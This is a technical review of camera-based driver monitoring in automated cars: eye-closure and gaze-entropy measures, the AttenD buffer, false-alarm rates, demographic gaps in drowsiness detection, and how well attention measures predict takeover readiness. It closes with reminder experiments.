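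How a measure of eye closure treats blinks can completely change its result. In *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers*, Shiferaw, Downey and colleagues (2018) recorded rested drivers blinking about 39 times a minute for 0.18 seconds each. After a night without sleep, the same drivers blinked 52 times a minute for 0.20 seconds each. If the full length of every blink counted as closure, their eyes would be closed about 12% of the time when rested and 18% after the sleepless night. But none of these blinks lasted longer than 0.3 seconds, so a measure that ignores closures under 0.4 seconds would count none of them. It would detect only the longer closures that occur as a driver gets closer to falling asleep.

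Two instruments can also give different results for the same people. In an experiment Abe describes, 22 young adults drove a simulator after a night without sleep, and one device showed a clear rise in eye closure while another showed no change. On a closed track, 29 hours without sleep raised PERCLOS in drivers aged 21 to 33 but not in those aged 50 to 65. PERCLOS also did not change in 41 people who had lost up to four hours of sleep, which is much more common than staying awake all night.

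PERCLOS is therefore best at detecting people who are close to falling asleep. It was never meant to detect distraction.

### Gaze entropy

Gaze entropy measures how spread out or unpredictable the driver's gaze is. The software divides the view into cells and counts how often the eyes come to rest in each. If *pᵢ* is the share of fixations that land in cell *i*, the stationary gaze entropy is

*Hₛ* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

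Gaze entropy is measured in bits. A driver who divides fixations equally among four cells has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four cells. If 85% of fixations are in one cell and 5% are in each of the others, the entropy is 0.85 bits. Researchers usually divide the entropy by the maximum to get a value between 0 and 1, which is 1.0 in the first example and 0.42 in the second.

A second version, gaze transition entropy, takes account of order. If *p*(*j*|*i*) is the probability that the eyes go next to cell *j* when they are now in cell *i*, then

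*Hₜ* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*), with *j* ≠ *i*

A driver whose gaze strictly alternates between road and mirror has a stationary entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two locations, but a transition entropy of zero, because each gaze shift is completely predictable.

Shiferaw and colleagues had nine people drive an instrumented car on a closed track, once rested and once after a night without sleep. Both kinds of gaze entropy rose after the sleepless night, meaning that the drivers spread their gaze more widely and moved it in a less orderly way. PERCLOS would miss this change because it measures only eyelid closure, and the change occurred even while the drivers' eyes were open. Six of the nine gave up before the end of the two-hour drive, and the track had no other traffic, so it is uncertain how much entropy would change on a busy road.

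Shiferaw's drivers wore an eye tracker on a cap. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction*, instead calculated both measures from a driver monitoring camera, using two-minute stretches of hands-off Level 2 driving in a simulator. They also cite evidence that mental workload lowers gaze entropy. If tiredness raises it and workload lowers it, a car can't detect both problems by checking for change in only one direction.

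Small cells also make estimates of transition entropy unstable, according to *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving*, because they multiply the number of possible transitions, many of which never occur in the data. Shiferaw's rested drivers made about 77 fixations a minute, so a minute of driving gives 76 transitions from one fixation to the next. Ten cells already allow 90 different transitions, and a grid fine enough to separate the road from the mirror allows far more. Transition entropy therefore needs either very coarse cells or long recordings, which delay the warning.

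### Three ways to time a glance

A car that has to warn the driver within seconds usually times off-road glances directly. The simplest rule uses a timer that starts when the eyes leave the road and resets when they return. EU law uses such a rule, with a limit of 3.5 seconds at higher speeds for looking down at where a phone would be. Because the timer resets after each glance, a driver can type a whole message in one-second glances without reaching the limit.

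A moving window closes this loophole by adding up all the time the driver spent looking away over, for example, the last six seconds. But it gives those six seconds equal weight and ignores everything before them. A glance away therefore counts in full until it leaves the window, even if the driver has watched the road carefully since.

The third rule is a buffer, which works like a small tank of attention that drains while the driver looks away and refills afterwards. The best-known example is AttenD, developed at the Swedish road research institute VTI. Kircher and colleagues give its settings:

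- The buffer holds at most 2 seconds.
- It drains while the driver looks outside the "field relevant for driving", meaning the parts of the windows within a 90-degree circle ahead, not counting the mirrors.
- A look at a mirror or the speedometer costs nothing for the first second.
- When the eyes return to the road, refilling starts after 0.1 seconds, to allow for refocusing and for the mind to return to driving.
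- At zero, the driver counts as distracted. The car then gives a warning if it is travelling faster than 50 km/h and the driver is not indicating, braking or steering sharply.

The table compares the rules, assuming the buffer refills as fast as it drains and the window has an illustrative limit of 3 seconds. Times count from the start of the first glance.

| What the driver does | Single-glance timer, 3.5 s | Window, 3 s in any 6 s | AttenD buffer, 2 s |
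|---|---|---|---|
| Looks down for 4 s without a break | 3.5 s | 3.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Texts: 1.2 s down, 0.5 s up, repeatedly | Never | 4.0 s | 2.9 s |
| Tunes the radio: 1 s down, 2 s up, repeatedly | Never | Never | Never |

In the texting case, the first glance away from the road reduces the buffer from 2.0 to 0.8 seconds. The half-second look back at the road restores only 0.4 seconds, because refilling starts after a short delay. This brings the buffer to 1.2 seconds, which the second glance away drains completely.

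AttenD's main limitation is that it takes little account of the traffic. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) classifies the basic version as accounting for the driver's attention but not the traffic scene, although AttenD can also base warnings on how critical the situation is. Two seconds spent looking at a phone drain the buffer by the same amount on an empty motorway as behind a braking lorry. A driver can also keep the buffer full by staring at the car ahead without ever checking a mirror, which would be poor preparation for changing lanes in a takeover.

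*Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* proposes a successor, AttenD2.0, to deal with this. AttenD2.0 has separate buffers for the windscreen, the side windows, the mirrors and the instrument cluster, according to *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021). Near a slip road where traffic joins, the requirements for the mirrors and side windows become stricter, and at low speed the speedometer matters less. The driver counts as inattentive if any buffer runs empty. This suits the demands of a takeover better, but the car then needs a good map and good external sensors as well as a good camera.

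### How often the verdict is wrong

To count errors, researchers need to know when a driver really was distracted, but there is no agreed standard for deciding this. In Kircher and colleagues' field trial, seven people drove an instrumented Saab for about a month. AttenD triggered an average of 564 warnings per driver, or about one every 8 kilometres, with big differences between drivers. PRC fell at the same moments, so the two methods agree, but both measure looking away from the road and could easily make the same mistakes. The researchers lacked the budget to check the video for what the drivers had been doing.

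In a simulator, experimenters at least know when they have given the driver a distracting task. In NHTSA's *Distraction Detection Algorithm Evaluation* (2013), drivers aged 25 to 50 followed an animated bug on a screen in the back seat, searched for a target among arrows on a display beside the wheel, and listened to flight information they had to remember. The study tested whether four algorithms could detect this distraction from eye-tracking data. They included a six-second window, AttenD, and a method of Victor's that combines PRC with long glances. The simulator centre, NADS, had added head and seat sensors to Victor's method.

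All four methods did well when drivers turned round to look at the bug. Victor's method was clearly the best on the arrows. AttenD caught most of the distraction, but even at its most cautious setting it also flagged about 40% of the cases in which drivers were not distracted. Only Victor's method was designed to detect the listening task, which left the eyes free, and it did so imprecisely but better than chance. Cameras have improved since these tests, but the difficulty with the listening task has little to do with camera quality.

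For detecting drowsiness, Deans and colleagues cite a review that gives accuracies of 72 to nearly 100% for camera-based methods, 70 to 97% for bodily signals, and as low as 62% for steering and lane position. Most of these figures come from laboratories, and many from recordings of people pretending to yawn, so they probably overstate how well the methods work.

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, cite a large study of everyday driving in which fewer than 2% of ordinary stretches showed visible drowsiness. At a rate of 2%, 1,000 stretches would include 20 drowsy ones. A detector that catches 95% of drowsy stretches and wrongly flags 5% of the others would then raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

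Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus that monitor the driver with an infrared camera. Of those who had received a drowsiness alert in the previous month, 81% said they had been alerted when they were not drowsy. Distraction alerts did better, with 84% of users agreeing that the system could accurately detect when they were looking at the road and only 9% thinking it had missed something. Just 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, so they may not be typical.

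Some of the "false" distraction alerts were probably correct. Of the drivers who felt they had been alerted without being distracted, 37% had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which the system should detect. Another 52% had been changing lanes. The turn signal suspends the alerts, so some of these drivers may not have been signalling. But among those who said they had rarely or never been looking away, the most common explanation was shifting in their seat, followed by touching their face, and these alerts look like measurement errors.

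### Faces that are harder to read

Anything that hides the eyes or changes their appearance can cause errors. Deans and colleagues list glasses, sunglasses, facial hair, skin colour, narrow eye openings, and changes in posture or distance from the camera. Darkness is less of a problem because the camera uses infrared, and AAA found no notable difference between day and night. It also found that low sun shining directly on the driver's face modestly delayed alerts when the driver moved only their eyes.

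In some cases the car can detect that the measurement has failed. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system will not engage, or becomes unavailable, if the camera cannot find the driver's eyes, for example behind very dark glasses or lenses that block infrared. A cheap retrofit device described by Deans and colleagues offers less protection. Its instructions exclude people with one eye, white eyebrows, or pronounced scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows, which rules out many older drivers.

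Early research selected participants whose faces were easy to track. VTI's field trial, for example, excluded people who wore glasses, a beard or heavy mascara, so its results cannot show how well the tracker would have worked on them.

ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, published by an EU-funded project in November 2026, audited six drowsiness-detection models on about 2,000 images of more varied faces. Half of the images showed drowsy drivers. Five people labelled each image for perceived ethnicity and gender, glasses and facial hair. The researchers tested every model on both the whole picture and the face alone, and scored it by F1, which combines the share of drowsy drivers it detected with the share of its alarms that were correct.

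The gap between the best- and worst-served ethnic groups was 27 to 42 points out of 100 in every test. The models most often did badly on African and Middle Eastern drivers. The Middle Eastern group was one of the largest, so a shortage of test images does not explain this. One model missed 31% of drowsy women but only 15% of drowsy men, a difference its overall accuracy did not show. The models did worse on drivers with glasses in 9 of the 12 tests.

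Bearded drivers fared better in 9 of the 12. A beard does not make tiredness easier to see, so ALFIE suggests that the models may have learned accidental patterns in their training pictures. Five of the six models were publicly available and the sixth was the researchers' own. All six judged still images, whereas a car's camera can follow the eyelids over time. The gaps may be smaller in production cars, but nobody outside the companies can tell without published results broken down by group.

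## How well do attention measures predict a good takeover?

Attention measures predict takeovers somewhat better than guesswork, but not well enough to reliably identify which drivers will be slow. Researchers have tried to predict how quickly each person would take over by recording where they look, how they blink, how much they sweat and how capable they feel. Most of this work was done in simulators, and some of the software was probably tested on people whose other takeovers were in its training data. Predictions would probably be less accurate for a new driver in a real car.

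### Signals from before the request

To estimate whether its driver is ready, a car can only use measurements taken before the takeover request. In the experiment closest to real driving, *Eye movements predict driver reaction time to takeover request in automated driving* (Wu, Kihara and colleagues, 2021), 36 people rode in an automated vehicle on a test track for about 32 minutes, with a critical takeover request at the end. A driver monitoring camera recorded their eyes, and the researchers took five measures from the last two minutes before the request. They used stepwise regression, which adds or drops measures one at a time to find the combination that best fits the data.

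Drivers reacted more slowly if they had made fewer large saccades (jumps of the eyes between points), more medium-sized saccades, and if their saccades were slower. This makes sense if drivers who make few large saccades are scanning less of the scene. The takeover also came after half an hour of uneventful riding, so the drivers hadn't practised one just before. But with five candidate measures and only 36 reaction times, a stepwise procedure can easily keep a measure that fits by chance. A good fit to these drivers also gives little idea of how large the equation's error would be for a new driver.

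AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) compared predictions based on data from different periods before a takeover. In a simulator, 32 people with an average age of 26 played Tetris until they had to take over. Periods of 9 to 14 seconds before the takeover worked best, with a peak at 11. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The most useful signal was change in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, followed by heart rate. Gaze may have been at a disadvantage in this study because people playing Tetris are nearly all looking away from the road, so their gaze does little to distinguish them.

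Kim and Jo (2026), in *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, used software to predict whether a driver would need more than four seconds to take over. They chose this limit because UN rules require a car to escalate its request if the driver hasn't taken over by then. The participants texted, drank water or watched the traffic during two minutes of simulated automated driving, and then had to press a button to start driving manually. The software based its predictions on which task they were doing, how much of the time they had looked at the road or at a display with traffic information, their age and driving experience, and their answers about their driving habits.

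The software classified 77% of the 78 takeovers correctly, but only 25 were slow, so answering "fast" every time would have scored 68%. Based on the rates that Kim and Jo report, it caught 17 of the 25 slow takeovers and wrongly flagged 10 of the 53 fast ones. It relied mostly on the task, which accounted for 53% of the total input importance, while gaze accounted for 8%. Given only the task, it caught 23 of the slow takeovers but also flagged 28 of the fast ones. A camera that can recognise a phone in the driver's hand may therefore provide much of the useful information, but with many false alarms.

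The measurement itself can also fail. Kim and Jo recruited 46 people for the experiment but could use data from only 26, mainly because the eye tracking failed for 15 participants.

Mental workload also seems to predict takeover time. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to prevention*, estimated workload from the eye movements of 44 people driving on simulated expressway ramps. Takeovers took longer when workload was higher, particularly where the scene looked safe but demanded a lot of thought. Their model could also predict risky interactions, such as another car cutting in, up to 0.78 seconds ahead. That much warning is useful for preparing the brakes, but it's much shorter than an average takeover.

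Some models have scored higher. *EEG-based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance* reports 84.2% accuracy for software that predicted takeover quality from the brain activity of 72 people, each of whom took over eight times. Observers rated the quality as high, medium or low from videos. These ratings account for more than speed, but they are subjective, and the drivers had to wear electrodes. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites accuracies of 83 to 96% for DeepTake, a model that predicts whether drivers intend to take over, when they will do so, and how well.

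These percentages depend heavily on how researchers group the takeovers. DeepTake sorted takeover times into under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds, and over 7 seconds. Drivers who need 3.1 and 6.9 seconds are therefore in the same class, although at 120 km/h the slower one travels 127 metres further before acting. Accuracy can also be high despite poor detection when bad takeovers are uncommon. Kim and Jo cite a model, developed on 828 takeovers, that was right 84% of the time but had an F1 score of only 64%.

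### How much better than a guess?

The simplest way to predict takeover times is to guess the average for everyone. The statistic R² measures how much a model improves on this. It is 0 if the model does no better than the average and 1 if every prediction is exact.

By this standard, the results from Delft University of Technology are modest. For *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (2025), Liang, Calvert and colleagues had 57 people each take over nine times in the university's simulator, with a time budget of 7 seconds. Before each takeover, the drivers did a visual memory task of varying difficulty, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre on the road. Afterwards, the researchers asked them how demanding the takeover had been and how capable they had felt. The difference between capability and demand is the driver's perceived spare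 capacity.

A model that used only spare capacity predicted takeover times with an average error of 0.94 seconds and an R² of 0.13. A model that used 13 driver characteristics, including age, yearly mileage, driving style and trust in the automation, had an average error of 1.00 seconds and an R² of 0.01. Using both kinds of information hardly improved the predictions over spare capacity alone.

The same paper contains a much more impressive number. Between spare capacity and *average* takeover time, the correlation is −0.98, almost a perfect straight line:

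average takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × perceived spare capacity

Drivers who felt that their capability just matched the demand took about 3.0 seconds on average to take over, and those who scored two points higher took about 2.35. The line relating scores to times was fitted to averages, which remove most of the differences between individuals. For single takeovers, the correlation between the model's predictions and the actual times was only 0.40. The line would therefore help an engineer estimate how much slower drivers will be in a more demanding situation, but it would not help a car much to predict whether its driver is about to be slow.

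In *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel*, Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues (2025) at the University of Leeds used software to predict when a driver would first steer or brake to avoid a collision, based on data from the last five seconds before the takeover request. The average error was 0.275 seconds. The study used 105 takeovers by 33 drivers of a simulated Level 2 car. Seeing Machines, which makes driver monitoring systems, supplied the camera and some of the funding.

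The Leeds model's error of 0.275 seconds is less than a third of Delft's 0.94, partly because the Leeds drivers' times varied much less. In the most urgent cases they had 3 or 4 seconds before a collision, which left little room for variation. The published errors imply that individual times had a standard deviation of about 0.46 seconds at Leeds and 1.3 at Delft, so guessing the average every time would also have been much more accurate at Leeds. The Leeds model still improved on that guess by more than the Delft model did, with an R² of 0.44, although Gonçalves and colleagues also write that it explains 35% of the variance. They describe the results as preliminary.

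Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) analyzed the Delft experiment further in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They predicted takeover performance from driver characteristics, then added measures of situation awareness from eye-tracking glasses and the drivers' own ratings. The added measures reduced the average prediction error by 13% for the time until drivers looked back at the road, by 10% for the time until they pressed the button to take control, and by less than 6%, from 1.01 to 0.95 seconds, for takeover time itself. Attention measures seem to predict the quick, almost automatic steps better than the deliberate action that follows them.

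A car may not be able to achieve even these improvements. The recordings ran from 30 seconds before the takeover request until the driver had finished changing lanes, and some of the gaze measures used to predict takeover time, such as how soon the driver first looked at a side mirror, can only be taken after the request. Drivers who took longer also tended to check the side mirrors more, so some of them were probably being careful, and software that learns to predict slowness will score them worse for it. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that aggressive drivers responded faster but were less stable afterwards.

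The table brings these experiments together. Their results are not directly comparable, because they predicted different things.

| Experiment | People | What the software used | What it predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 36, test track | Eye movements, last 2 minutes | Reaction time | Three eye measures went with slower reactions |
| AAA Foundation | 32, simulator | Skin, heart and eyes, best at 9–14 seconds | Takeover performance | Skin conductance most useful |
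| Kim and Jo | 26, simulator | Task, gaze, age and habits, over 2 minutes | Slower than 4 seconds or not | 77% correct, against 68% for always guessing "fast" |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 33, simulator | Gaze, blinks, driver profile and situation, last 5 seconds | Time to first evasive action | Average error 0.275 s, R² 0.44 |
| Liang and colleagues, spare capacity | 57, simulator | Questionnaire after each takeover | Takeover time | Average error 0.94 s, R² 0.13 |
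| Liang and colleagues, all measures | 57, simulator | Gaze, self-ratings and driver profile, partly after the request | Takeover time | Average error 0.88 s |
| Shao and colleagues | 44, simulator | Workload from eye tracking, driving style, risk | Takeover time | Higher workload went with slower takeovers |

### Does it matter more who the driver is, or what state they are in?

Researchers at Leeds and Delft reached nearly opposite conclusions about the value of driver profiles. Gonçalves and colleagues at Leeds found that the driver's profile was highly predictive and might matter more than the usual gaze measures. Whether the driver had advanced training changed the predicted reaction time by an average of 0.215 seconds, more than any other input. Driving experience and age changed it by 0.09 and 0.08 seconds, about the same as time spent looking at the road. Liang and colleagues at Delft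 concluded that monitoring the driver's mental state may be more useful than collecting a detailed profile.

The two experiments had quite different participants. Twelve of the 34 drivers recruited at Leeds, including police officers, ambulance drivers and firefighters, had advanced training. Their practice in responding to emergencies probably made a difference. The Delft researchers had no such group. They asked participants to rate their own driving skill, and very few described themselves as "inexperienced". A profile can only predict differences that exist among the participants and that the questions capture.

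The takeovers also differed in urgency. Some of the Leeds drivers' takeovers were emergencies, where professional training is most likely to help. The Delft drivers had 7 seconds to take over, and Liang and colleagues describe their scenarios as not time-critical, so takeover times there probably depended more on when drivers chose to act.

But the biggest problem is that the teams defined the driver's state differently. Leeds used camera measurements from before the request, while Delft used a questionnaire that drivers answered after the takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. One of the statements they rated was "I responded to the takeover request promptly". The predictor therefore includes the driver's own opinion of the outcome, so some correlation is to be expected. Even so, spare capacity explained only 13% of the variation. Kim and Jo make the related objection that a car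 cannot collect these answers in time to use them.

To imitate glances at a phone, the Leeds experimenters covered the driving scene with a grey screen for three seconds in every nine. The camera-based AttenD attention buffer counted this as time with the eyes off the road, so its level depended largely on the experimenters' schedule. The researchers dropped AttenD from the final model, along with gaze entropy and glances at the mirrors, because it added nothing, but this is weak evidence that it would be useless in a car whose driver really is reading messages.

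At Leeds, the driver's profile predicted better than most of the gaze measures, while at Delft, people's feelings about a takeover predicted better than their profile. These findings can both be true if gaze is a poor guide to how capable someone feels. The Leeds results also give some support to measuring the driver's state, since a blink measure related to fatigue was the second most influential input.

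In the Delft data, driver characteristics had a correlation of 0.48 with perceived spare capacity, which had a correlation of 0.40 with takeover time. If characteristics affect takeover time only through perceived spare capacity, their correlation with takeover time should be about 0.48 × 0.40, or 0.19. The actual correlation was 0.20. This is a rough check, but the result fits Liang and colleagues' explanation that a driver's profile affects takeovers through their state of mind.

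From the evidence so far, knowing about a driver's training seems useful in an emergency, but the evidence that age matters is weak. Kim and Jo found that drivers who were slow to take over were older, but the much larger meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age. To settle the question, researchers would need to record both the driver's profile and state before the takeover request, in the same urgent takeovers, and test the predictions on new drivers.

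### Testing on drivers the software already knows

Researchers normally test a model on data they held back from training. This is easy to get wrong with takeovers because each participant usually takes over several times, so data from the same person can end up in both the training and test sets.

A 61-year-old in an experiment might consistently need about five seconds to take over. If the software trains on two of her takeovers and is tested on the third, it can predict the third correctly by linking "61 years old, 40 years of experience, no advanced training" with five seconds. That result doesn't show that older drivers are slow, because the link comes from her own takeovers and another 61-year-old might need only two seconds.

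This kind of leakage particularly inflates the apparent predictive value of a driver's profile, because age and experience stay the same from one takeover to the next and together almost identify the driver. Gaze changes each time, so it identifies drivers less easily. Gonçalves and colleagues divided their takeovers into five parts and tested the model on each part in turn, but they do not mention keeping each driver's takeovers together. If they divided them at random, with about three takeovers per driver, the model would already have trained on the same driver for roughly 96% of the takeovers it was tested on. Leakage may therefore account for some of the apparent value of the Leeds profiles.

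Dividing takeovers at random can't fully explain the disagreement, though. The Delft team also describes a random division, with up to nine takeovers per driver, yet the profiles predicted almost nothing.

Kim and Jo avoided the problem by leaving out all of one driver's takeovers, training on the other 25 people, testing on the driver they had left out, and repeating this for everyone. Their 77% is therefore more trustworthy than many higher figures, but it is probably still somewhat too high, because they tried 21 sets of inputs and reported the one that scored best in this same test. With all 21 inputs, accuracy was 67%, slightly worse than always guessing "fast". It was 64% with three inputs, 76% with four and 74% with five. These jumps suggest that luck played a part in which set scored best. Choosing the inputs first and then testing them on another group of drivers would give a more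 reliable estimate.

Testing a model on drivers it was trained on is sometimes reasonable, because a private car often has the same driver every day. The AAA Foundation considers models that adapt to an individual promising. But such a model has to train on a person's earlier takeovers and predict later ones, and a reliable Level 3 car may provide very few takeovers to train on. Experiments make collecting this data look easier than it is by packing several takeovers into an hour. At Leeds, a takeover's position in the sequence influenced the prediction slightly more than the driver's years of experience did, probably because people were getting used to the experiment.

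### The same driver can be ready for one hazard and not another

All these models treat readiness mainly as something about the driver. In Azimi and colleagues' experiment at Villanova University, the situation on the road mattered more. The 38 participants, whose average age was 28, each took over six times in a simulator. Each time, they faced either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or a crashed vehicle blocking the left lane. Before the takeover request, they had been doing nothing else, having a conversation, or doing a spoken memory task.

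With no other task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds with the crash, measured from their first control action until they had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. They also braked harder and varied their speed more for the pedestrian. The conversation changed this time by less than 0.5 seconds and the memory task by about 0.05 seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant.

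Azimi and colleagues suggest that the crash was easier to handle than the pedestrian because it was stationary. Drivers could recognise the crash, choose a way round and take it, whereas they had to keep watching the pedestrian and adjust to what the person did.

However, the experiment does not prove that moving hazards are harder. The drivers always met the pedestrian first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the crash. The two situations also differed in urgency and how easy the hazard was to notice. And a longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse, since a driver who slows down and waits for the pedestrian has done nothing wrong.

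The study also does not prove that distraction is harmless. Its tasks left drivers' eyes and hands free, unlike texting. It timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first action, so the duration leaves out any delay before that action, which is where distraction might do the most harm. Even the effect on duration is very uncertain, because the results are compatible with the memory task making the manoeuvre almost two and a half seconds longer or shorter.

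A monitor that sees only the driver could record the same gaze, blinks and heartbeat before the pedestrian and before the crash. It would then have to give both the same readiness score, although one takeover would last nearly twice as long as the other. The Delft results also suggest that road conditions matter, because traffic density had the most influence on how much spare capacity drivers thought they had. A useful estimate of readiness would have to combine the driver's state with data about the road from the car's outward-facing sensors.

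This is possible when the car has identified the reason for the takeover request. If a Level 3 system has detected a blocked lane, it can take the lane and the surrounding traffic into account. In a silent failure, though, the readiness estimate relies on the automation's incorrect information about the road.

The driver's state also changes after the request. According to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, models trained in advance can be unreliable in the first three seconds after a handover, because the driver's mental state is changing quickly and the situation may be unlike anything in the training data.

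### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

Looking at a hazard makes it easier to respond, and monitoring systems usually treat eyes on the road as a good sign. But in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues showed that drivers can look straight at an obstacle and still drive into it. On a test track, participants supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not deal with it.

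Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into an object while looking at it. Telling drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise did not prevent these crashes.

A camera would have correctly classed these drivers as attentive, but they didn't understand that they had to act. Half an hour of good driving by the car had given them reason to expect that it would brake or steer this time too, and by the time it was clear that it wouldn't, it was too late. In situation awareness terms, they perceived the obstacle but wrongly predicted what their own car would do. People on a test track may also assume that the experimenters won't let them come to harm, so the share who crash on a real road could be lower.

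Trust is probably part of the explanation, and it can also distort drivers' own judgement. In the Delft experiment, trust in the automation influenced perceived spare capacity more than the difficulty of the memory task did, and drivers with more trust generally thought they had more capacity to spare. Liang and colleagues suggest that these drivers may underestimate the demands of a takeover or overestimate their own ability. The trust did no harm in the experiment because the automation always requested a takeover on time. If a system sometimes failed silently, a driver with the same trust could wait too long to act. Asking drivers whether they feel ready would therefore not make up for what the camera misses.

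Drivers whose minds are wandering can also look at the road without being ready to take over. Mind-wandering may be especially common when the driver has nothing to do but supervise, and there is a hint of this in the Villanova experiment. Drivers with no other task, whom researchers would normally treat as the relaxed group, rated mental demand 1.3 points higher than drivers doing the memory task did, and reported more effort and frustration.

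Azimi and colleagues offer two explanations. Passive monitoring may itself be tiring, because drivers have to stay alert for something rare while their minds drift, and a simple task may give their attention some structure. Or drivers may have partly ignored the memory task to watch the road, in which case the "distracted" group wasn't very distracted. The bodily signals don't show which explanation is right. Drivers with no other task had more skin responses in total, but the number per minute did not differ reliably, so part of the difference in totals may come from longer recordings.

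Body sensors may not be a reliable replacement for cameras. Skin conductance was the best predictor in the AAA Foundation's experiment, but in the Villanova study it did not rise with mental work as researchers usually expect. A car that treated low skin conductance as a sign that the driver was ready could easily be wrong.

### Why most alarms could be false

Predictions of readiness have the same problem with rare events as drowsiness alerts do. Suppose that 5% of drivers are unready at a given moment, and that a system detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the ready ones. Among 1,000 drivers:

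- 50 are unready, and the system flags 40 of them and misses 10.
- 950 are ready, and the system wrongly flags 95 of them.

The system raises 135 alarms, of which 40 are right, or about 30%. In general, if *p* is the share of drivers who are unready, *d* the share of them that the system detects, and *f* the share of ready drivers it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

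Overall, this system would be correct for 89.5% of drivers, while a useless system that never raised an alarm would be correct for 95%. This is another reason not to judge these models by accuracy alone.

The table shows what happens when the numbers change. The last row uses the detection and false-alarm rates from Kim and Jo's experiment.

| Drivers who are unready | Unready drivers detected | Ready drivers wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
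|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 5% | 68% | 19% | 16% |

Catching more of the unready drivers barely changes the share of alarms that are correct, but cutting the false alarm rate among ready drivers from 10% to 2% more than doubles it. Ready drivers outnumber unready ones 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

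In Kim and Jo's experiment, 63% of the alarms were correct. Only 16% are correct in this example, although the software is no worse, because only 5% of the drivers are unready, while 32% of the takeovers in the experiment were slow. Experimenters have good reason to create many slow takeovers, since they need examples to study, but the share of correct alarms they report will not carry over to roads where unready drivers are rarer.

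Nobody knows what share of drivers are unready to take over, and it surely varies with the road, the time of day, the level of automation and the manoeuvre required.

The absence of an alarm is more informative. In the original example, the system leaves 865 drivers unflagged, and only 10 of them (1.2%) are unready, compared with 5% of all drivers. But those 10 are a fifth of all the unready drivers, and the car would treat them as ready.

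## Does acting on attention readings make takeovers faster?

Reminders to watch the road probably help drivers take over sooner when the automation fails, but the experiments are small and few include a figure for how many seconds drivers gained. The evidence for sending distracted drivers an earlier takeover request is weaker, and the earlier request may not make them act any sooner.

A car can act on an attention reading at three points. When no takeover is expected, it can remind a driver who has looked away for too long. When a takeover is expected, it can send the request earlier if the driver is distracted. After the request, it can direct the driver's eyes to something they may have missed. Researchers have studied these interventions almost entirely in simulators, with one experiment on a test track.

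### Reminding drivers to look up

A reminder speeds up a takeover indirectly, by getting the driver to look at the road before the request comes. A driver who looked a few seconds ago already knows roughly where the other cars are, so they have less to find out. The effect could be larger in a silent failure, because a driver who isn't looking may not notice the failure at all.

*Using Driver State Detection in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) tested reminders in the University of Iowa's large moving simulator. Aisin, which supplied the driver monitoring camera, co-sponsored the study. The 24 participants spent about 40 minutes on a motorway at 65 mph (105 km/h) with the automation driving, and believed they would earn extra money by answering 100 trivia questions on a tablet. Eight received no attention alerts, eight saw a "Look Forward" message whenever they had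 looked away for about 30 seconds, and eight received earlier takeover requests instead.

The reminders were easy to avoid. The software used only the direction of the driver's face. It added one to a count for each second the face pointed more than 10 degrees away from the road ahead, and the count fell ten times as fast when the driver faced forward. Three seconds of facing forward therefore cancelled 30 seconds of looking at the tablet, so a driver who looked up for three seconds after every 29 would never have seen a reminder.

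Twice during the drive, the automation began to steer unsteadily in a curve, then switched off and sounded a takeover request. Drivers who had been getting reminders put their hands back on the wheel and steered sooner, and they drifted less far from the centre of the lane. Gaspar and colleagues plotted the response times without stating the averages, but their test statistics imply that the groups differed by about one standard deviation in both hand and steering times, which is a large effect, though the experiment was very small. If reminders did nothing, differences this big would occur by chance about 5% of the time for the hands and 7% for the steering.

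Drivers who received the reminders also faced the road ahead more, 35% of the time compared with 15% for drivers without them. When the experimenters suddenly blanked the screens and asked where the surrounding cars had been, drivers with reminders got 80% of the positions right and drivers without them got 73%. So the reminders seem to have worked even though drivers who received them still faced elsewhere about two-thirds of the time.

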